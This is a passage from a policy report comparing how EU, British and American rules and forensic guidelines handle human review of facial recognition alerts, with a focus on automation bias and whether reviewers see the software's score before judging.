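The last two arrangements could both satisfy the words "separately verified and confirmed". A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's answer still catches some mistakes, but the pair's agreement is worth only about a third as much as that of two blind reviewers. The blind pair also misses about seven more wanted people, so an organisation that wants to avoid missed matches has a reason to read the words as allowing the second reviewer to know the first answer.

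The records the Act requires will not show which reading an organisation has chosen. Under Article 12, systems of this kind must log who verified a result. The log need not include what each person saw, or whether the second reviewer answered before the first had shared their answer. An inspector could therefore find two names beside every match and still be unable to tell whether the second person added any evidence.

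### What British police guidance asks for

Police forces in England and Wales follow guidance that the College of Policing first published in March 2022 and still had on its website in June 2026. The guidance requires trained staff to review alerts and decide whether to act on them.

The College of Policing's list of terms makes an engagement officer mainly responsible for judging an alert, and that officer may then speak to the person. The system's operator helps "as needed". Two people may therefore judge an alert, but this isn't required, and nothing prevents the officer from hearing the operator's opinion first. The officer must consider the conditions, such as poor light or a face turned down, and factors related to the system.

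In the same guidance, the College of Policing asks for different senior officers to oversee the technology across the force, authorise a particular deployment and command it on the day. It does not ask for the same separation between the two people who judge the faces.

Forces must also produce training materials. According to the guidance, these should explain how to respond to an alert, what the technology can do, how it affects people, and the law on human rights, data and equality. The list does not include how to compare unfamiliar faces or how a system's answer can influence the person checking it. A force could teach both as part of responding to an alert, but someone could complete the required training without learning about either.

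The guidance does recognise, in its discussion of the equality duty, that an operator can be biased. This duty legally requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes and religions. Forces must find out how much bias exists in the system and the operator, and reduce it.

Automation bias matters for that duty too. Suppose the software raises 20 false alerts for one group and 10 for another of the same size. If the operator confirms every alert, officers will wrongly approach 20 people from the first group and 10 from the second. If the operator rejects 80% of the false alerts in both groups, officers will wrongly approach only 4 and 2. Independent review would therefore spare 16 people in the first group and 8 in the second, but it would not remove the software's bias, because people in the first group would still be twice as likely to be wrongly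 approached.

Police already have a tool that could measure part of what reviewers contribute. To test how often the cameras miss people, a force can put staff on a "Blue Watchlist" and have them walk through the crowd. If an alert correctly names one of these staff, an operator who rejects it has made a mistake. Counting such rejections would give the share of true alerts that operators reject, which ordinary logs do not show. It would not show how many false alerts they accept, and the test would not be valid if the operator recognised a colleague.

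Forces must delete false alerts as soon as possible, and within 31 days. This protects people the system has wrongly flagged, but it also limits how long an auditor has to check a reviewer's rejections.

Immigration officers work under separate instructions. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) describes a policy in which one trained Immigration Enforcement officer decides whether an alert is accurate and then whether to send colleagues to the person. An officer who makes both decisions might accept a weaker resemblance because the person seems important to stop. If the officer recorded the first decision before considering the second, a supervisor could at least see where the two differed.

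### The new British law

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would replace the current mixture of laws and guidance. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute that gives police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations when they use face recognition. A new independent body will check whether they comply.

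The accompanying press release, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government will write a legally binding code of practice for police in consultation with that body, and a separate code for businesses, including shops. The government also promises independent testing of the technology for bias by age, gender and race.

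The press release contains no commitment to test the people who check the results. It mentions human review only in a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who supports the technology "with a real police officer making the final decision". An officer who confirmed every alert would still be making the final decision, so that condition alone does not protect anyone from a false alert.

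William Webster, who oversees police use of these technologies as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but thought they lacked detail. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards Parliament will put in the law and which will go in the code. He also asks who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works well enough, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise.

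Webster had watched recent live deployments and seen forces work in different ways. Common national standards could reduce those differences and include a rule on what the reviewer sees before answering, though Webster does not ask for such a rule in his statement. In an audit, the Information Commissioner asked more generally for staff to understand their roles, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

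British police currently have no duty to record an answer before seeing the system's score. A code could require operators to do this, and the new body could then check the software's logs. Parliament would find it hard to specify a screen layout in a statute, and the layout might be out of date within a few years.

### American states and Detroit

The United States has no general federal law on how police should review a face match, so the rules depend on the state or city. Washington's law, passed in 2020, requires "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses face recognition to make a decision with legal effects, including in criminal justice. One or more trained people must review or oversee the decision and have the authority to change it. Colorado adopted almost the same wording in 2022.

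A reviewer needs the authority to change a decision, but that authority does not make the review independent. Volunteers in the experiments could always disagree with the system, and its answers still influenced them.

Washington requires regular training for people who operate face recognition, covering what it can and cannot do and how to interpret its output. Agencies must also test a system under operational conditions before they use it for decisions with legal effects. An agency could include its reviewers in that test and measure how many false matches they reject with and without seeing the system's answer, but the law does not require this. Police generally need a warrant for live identification, except in emergencies or to find missing people under a court order.

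Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, bans live identification. A match from stored images cannot be the only basis for probable cause, so police also need other evidence, obtained independently. Users must complete training that covers implicit bias, which usually means unconscious attitudes towards groups of people. Someone could learn to avoid racial stereotypes and still accept a doubtful match because the software suggested it.

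Maryland also forbids police to tell a witness before a line-up that face recognition picked out a particular suspect. The lawmakers evidently understood that knowing the system's result can influence a person who compares faces, but they did not apply the same precaution to the person who reviews the match.

The Detroit settlement of June 2024, which ended Robert Williams's lawsuit over his arrest, also deals mainly with what happens after the review. Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a photo line-up. Before putting a person in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and the department had to audit past cases in which it used the technology to obtain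 arrest warrants.

If the other evidence does not depend on appearance, these conditions protect people even when the reviewer has simply followed the software. They would be hard to apply to a live alert, because an officer must decide whether to approach someone before there is time to look for other evidence.

### Technical guidance

Guidance for specialists gives more detail about the reviewer's job, but police do not have to follow it. OSAC's framework for live systems calls for a suitably trained person to judge every alert and recommends training comparable to that of a "facial assessor", a role defined by the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG). FISWG describes assessment as a quick comparison made under time pressure, less rigorous than the other two kinds it defines, facial review and facial examination.

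That is a realistic description of work in a police van, and it means an operator's confirmation should carry less weight than a report from an examiner who has spent hours on the images. FISWG also includes bias among its training subjects.

OSAC treats the accuracy of a live system as a combination of the software's accuracy and the operator's decisions, and recommends measuring both. It gives formulas for the software's error rates, but for the operator it lists only the possible outcomes of an alert. It adds that people often don't know whether an operational alert was correct. A force could follow the framework closely and still finish a trial without knowing how many false alerts its operators had caught.

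Under the framework, alerts should also clearly distinguish missing or vulnerable people from suspected criminals. To avoid influencing the comparison, the software could show the category immediately after the operator answers.

The 2018 manual on facial image comparison from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) warns about bias and advises laboratories to limit the irrelevant case information that examiners receive. It is written for experts who prepare evidence for court and can have a colleague filter the case file first. An operator reviewing live alerts has no such colleague, so the software would have to do the filtering.

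The table compares these rules and guidelines.

| Rule or guidance | Who checks the match | Training | Second person or other check | Protection against influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | At least two people | Required | Both must confirm, but the law can exempt police and border agencies | Awareness of automation bias |
| College of Policing | Engagement officer | Required | Operator helps if needed | General duty to reduce operator bias |
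| Washington | One or more people who can change the decision | Required | Other evidence for probable cause | None specified |
| Maryland, stored images only | Trained staff | Required, including implicit bias | Other evidence for probable cause | Witness must not know about the match |
| Detroit settlement, stored images | Left to department policy | Required | Other evidence before a line-up or arrest | Limits on line-ups after a search |
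| OSAC | Operator | Recommended | Other ways to confirm identity | None specified |
| FISWG | Assessor, reviewer or examiner | Recommended | Depends on the role | Training about bias |
| ENFSI | Forensic examiner | Recommended | Depends on the laboratory | Less irrelevant case information |

### Why the rules leave the score visible

Regulators have said little about why a reviewer should be allowed to see the score. OSAC does not include the score in its list of what an alert should contain, but it does not tell forces to hide it. The College of Policing asks officers to consider factors related to the system, and a force might take these to include the score. The College does not discuss whether seeing the score could affect the comparison.

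Article 14 comes closest to giving a reason to show reviewers the score. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Nobody can interpret a score they never see, and an operator who saw a run of oddly high scores for poor images might realise something was wrong with the camera or the software. A supplier could reasonably conclude that permanently hiding the score would break the rule.

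Delaying the score would not conflict with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not specify when the overseer must see the output. The software could show the score immediately after the reviewer's first answer, and the reviewer could then interpret, question and overrule it as the Act requires. A supplier that built its screens this way would also do more to counter automation bias than one that only printed a warning.
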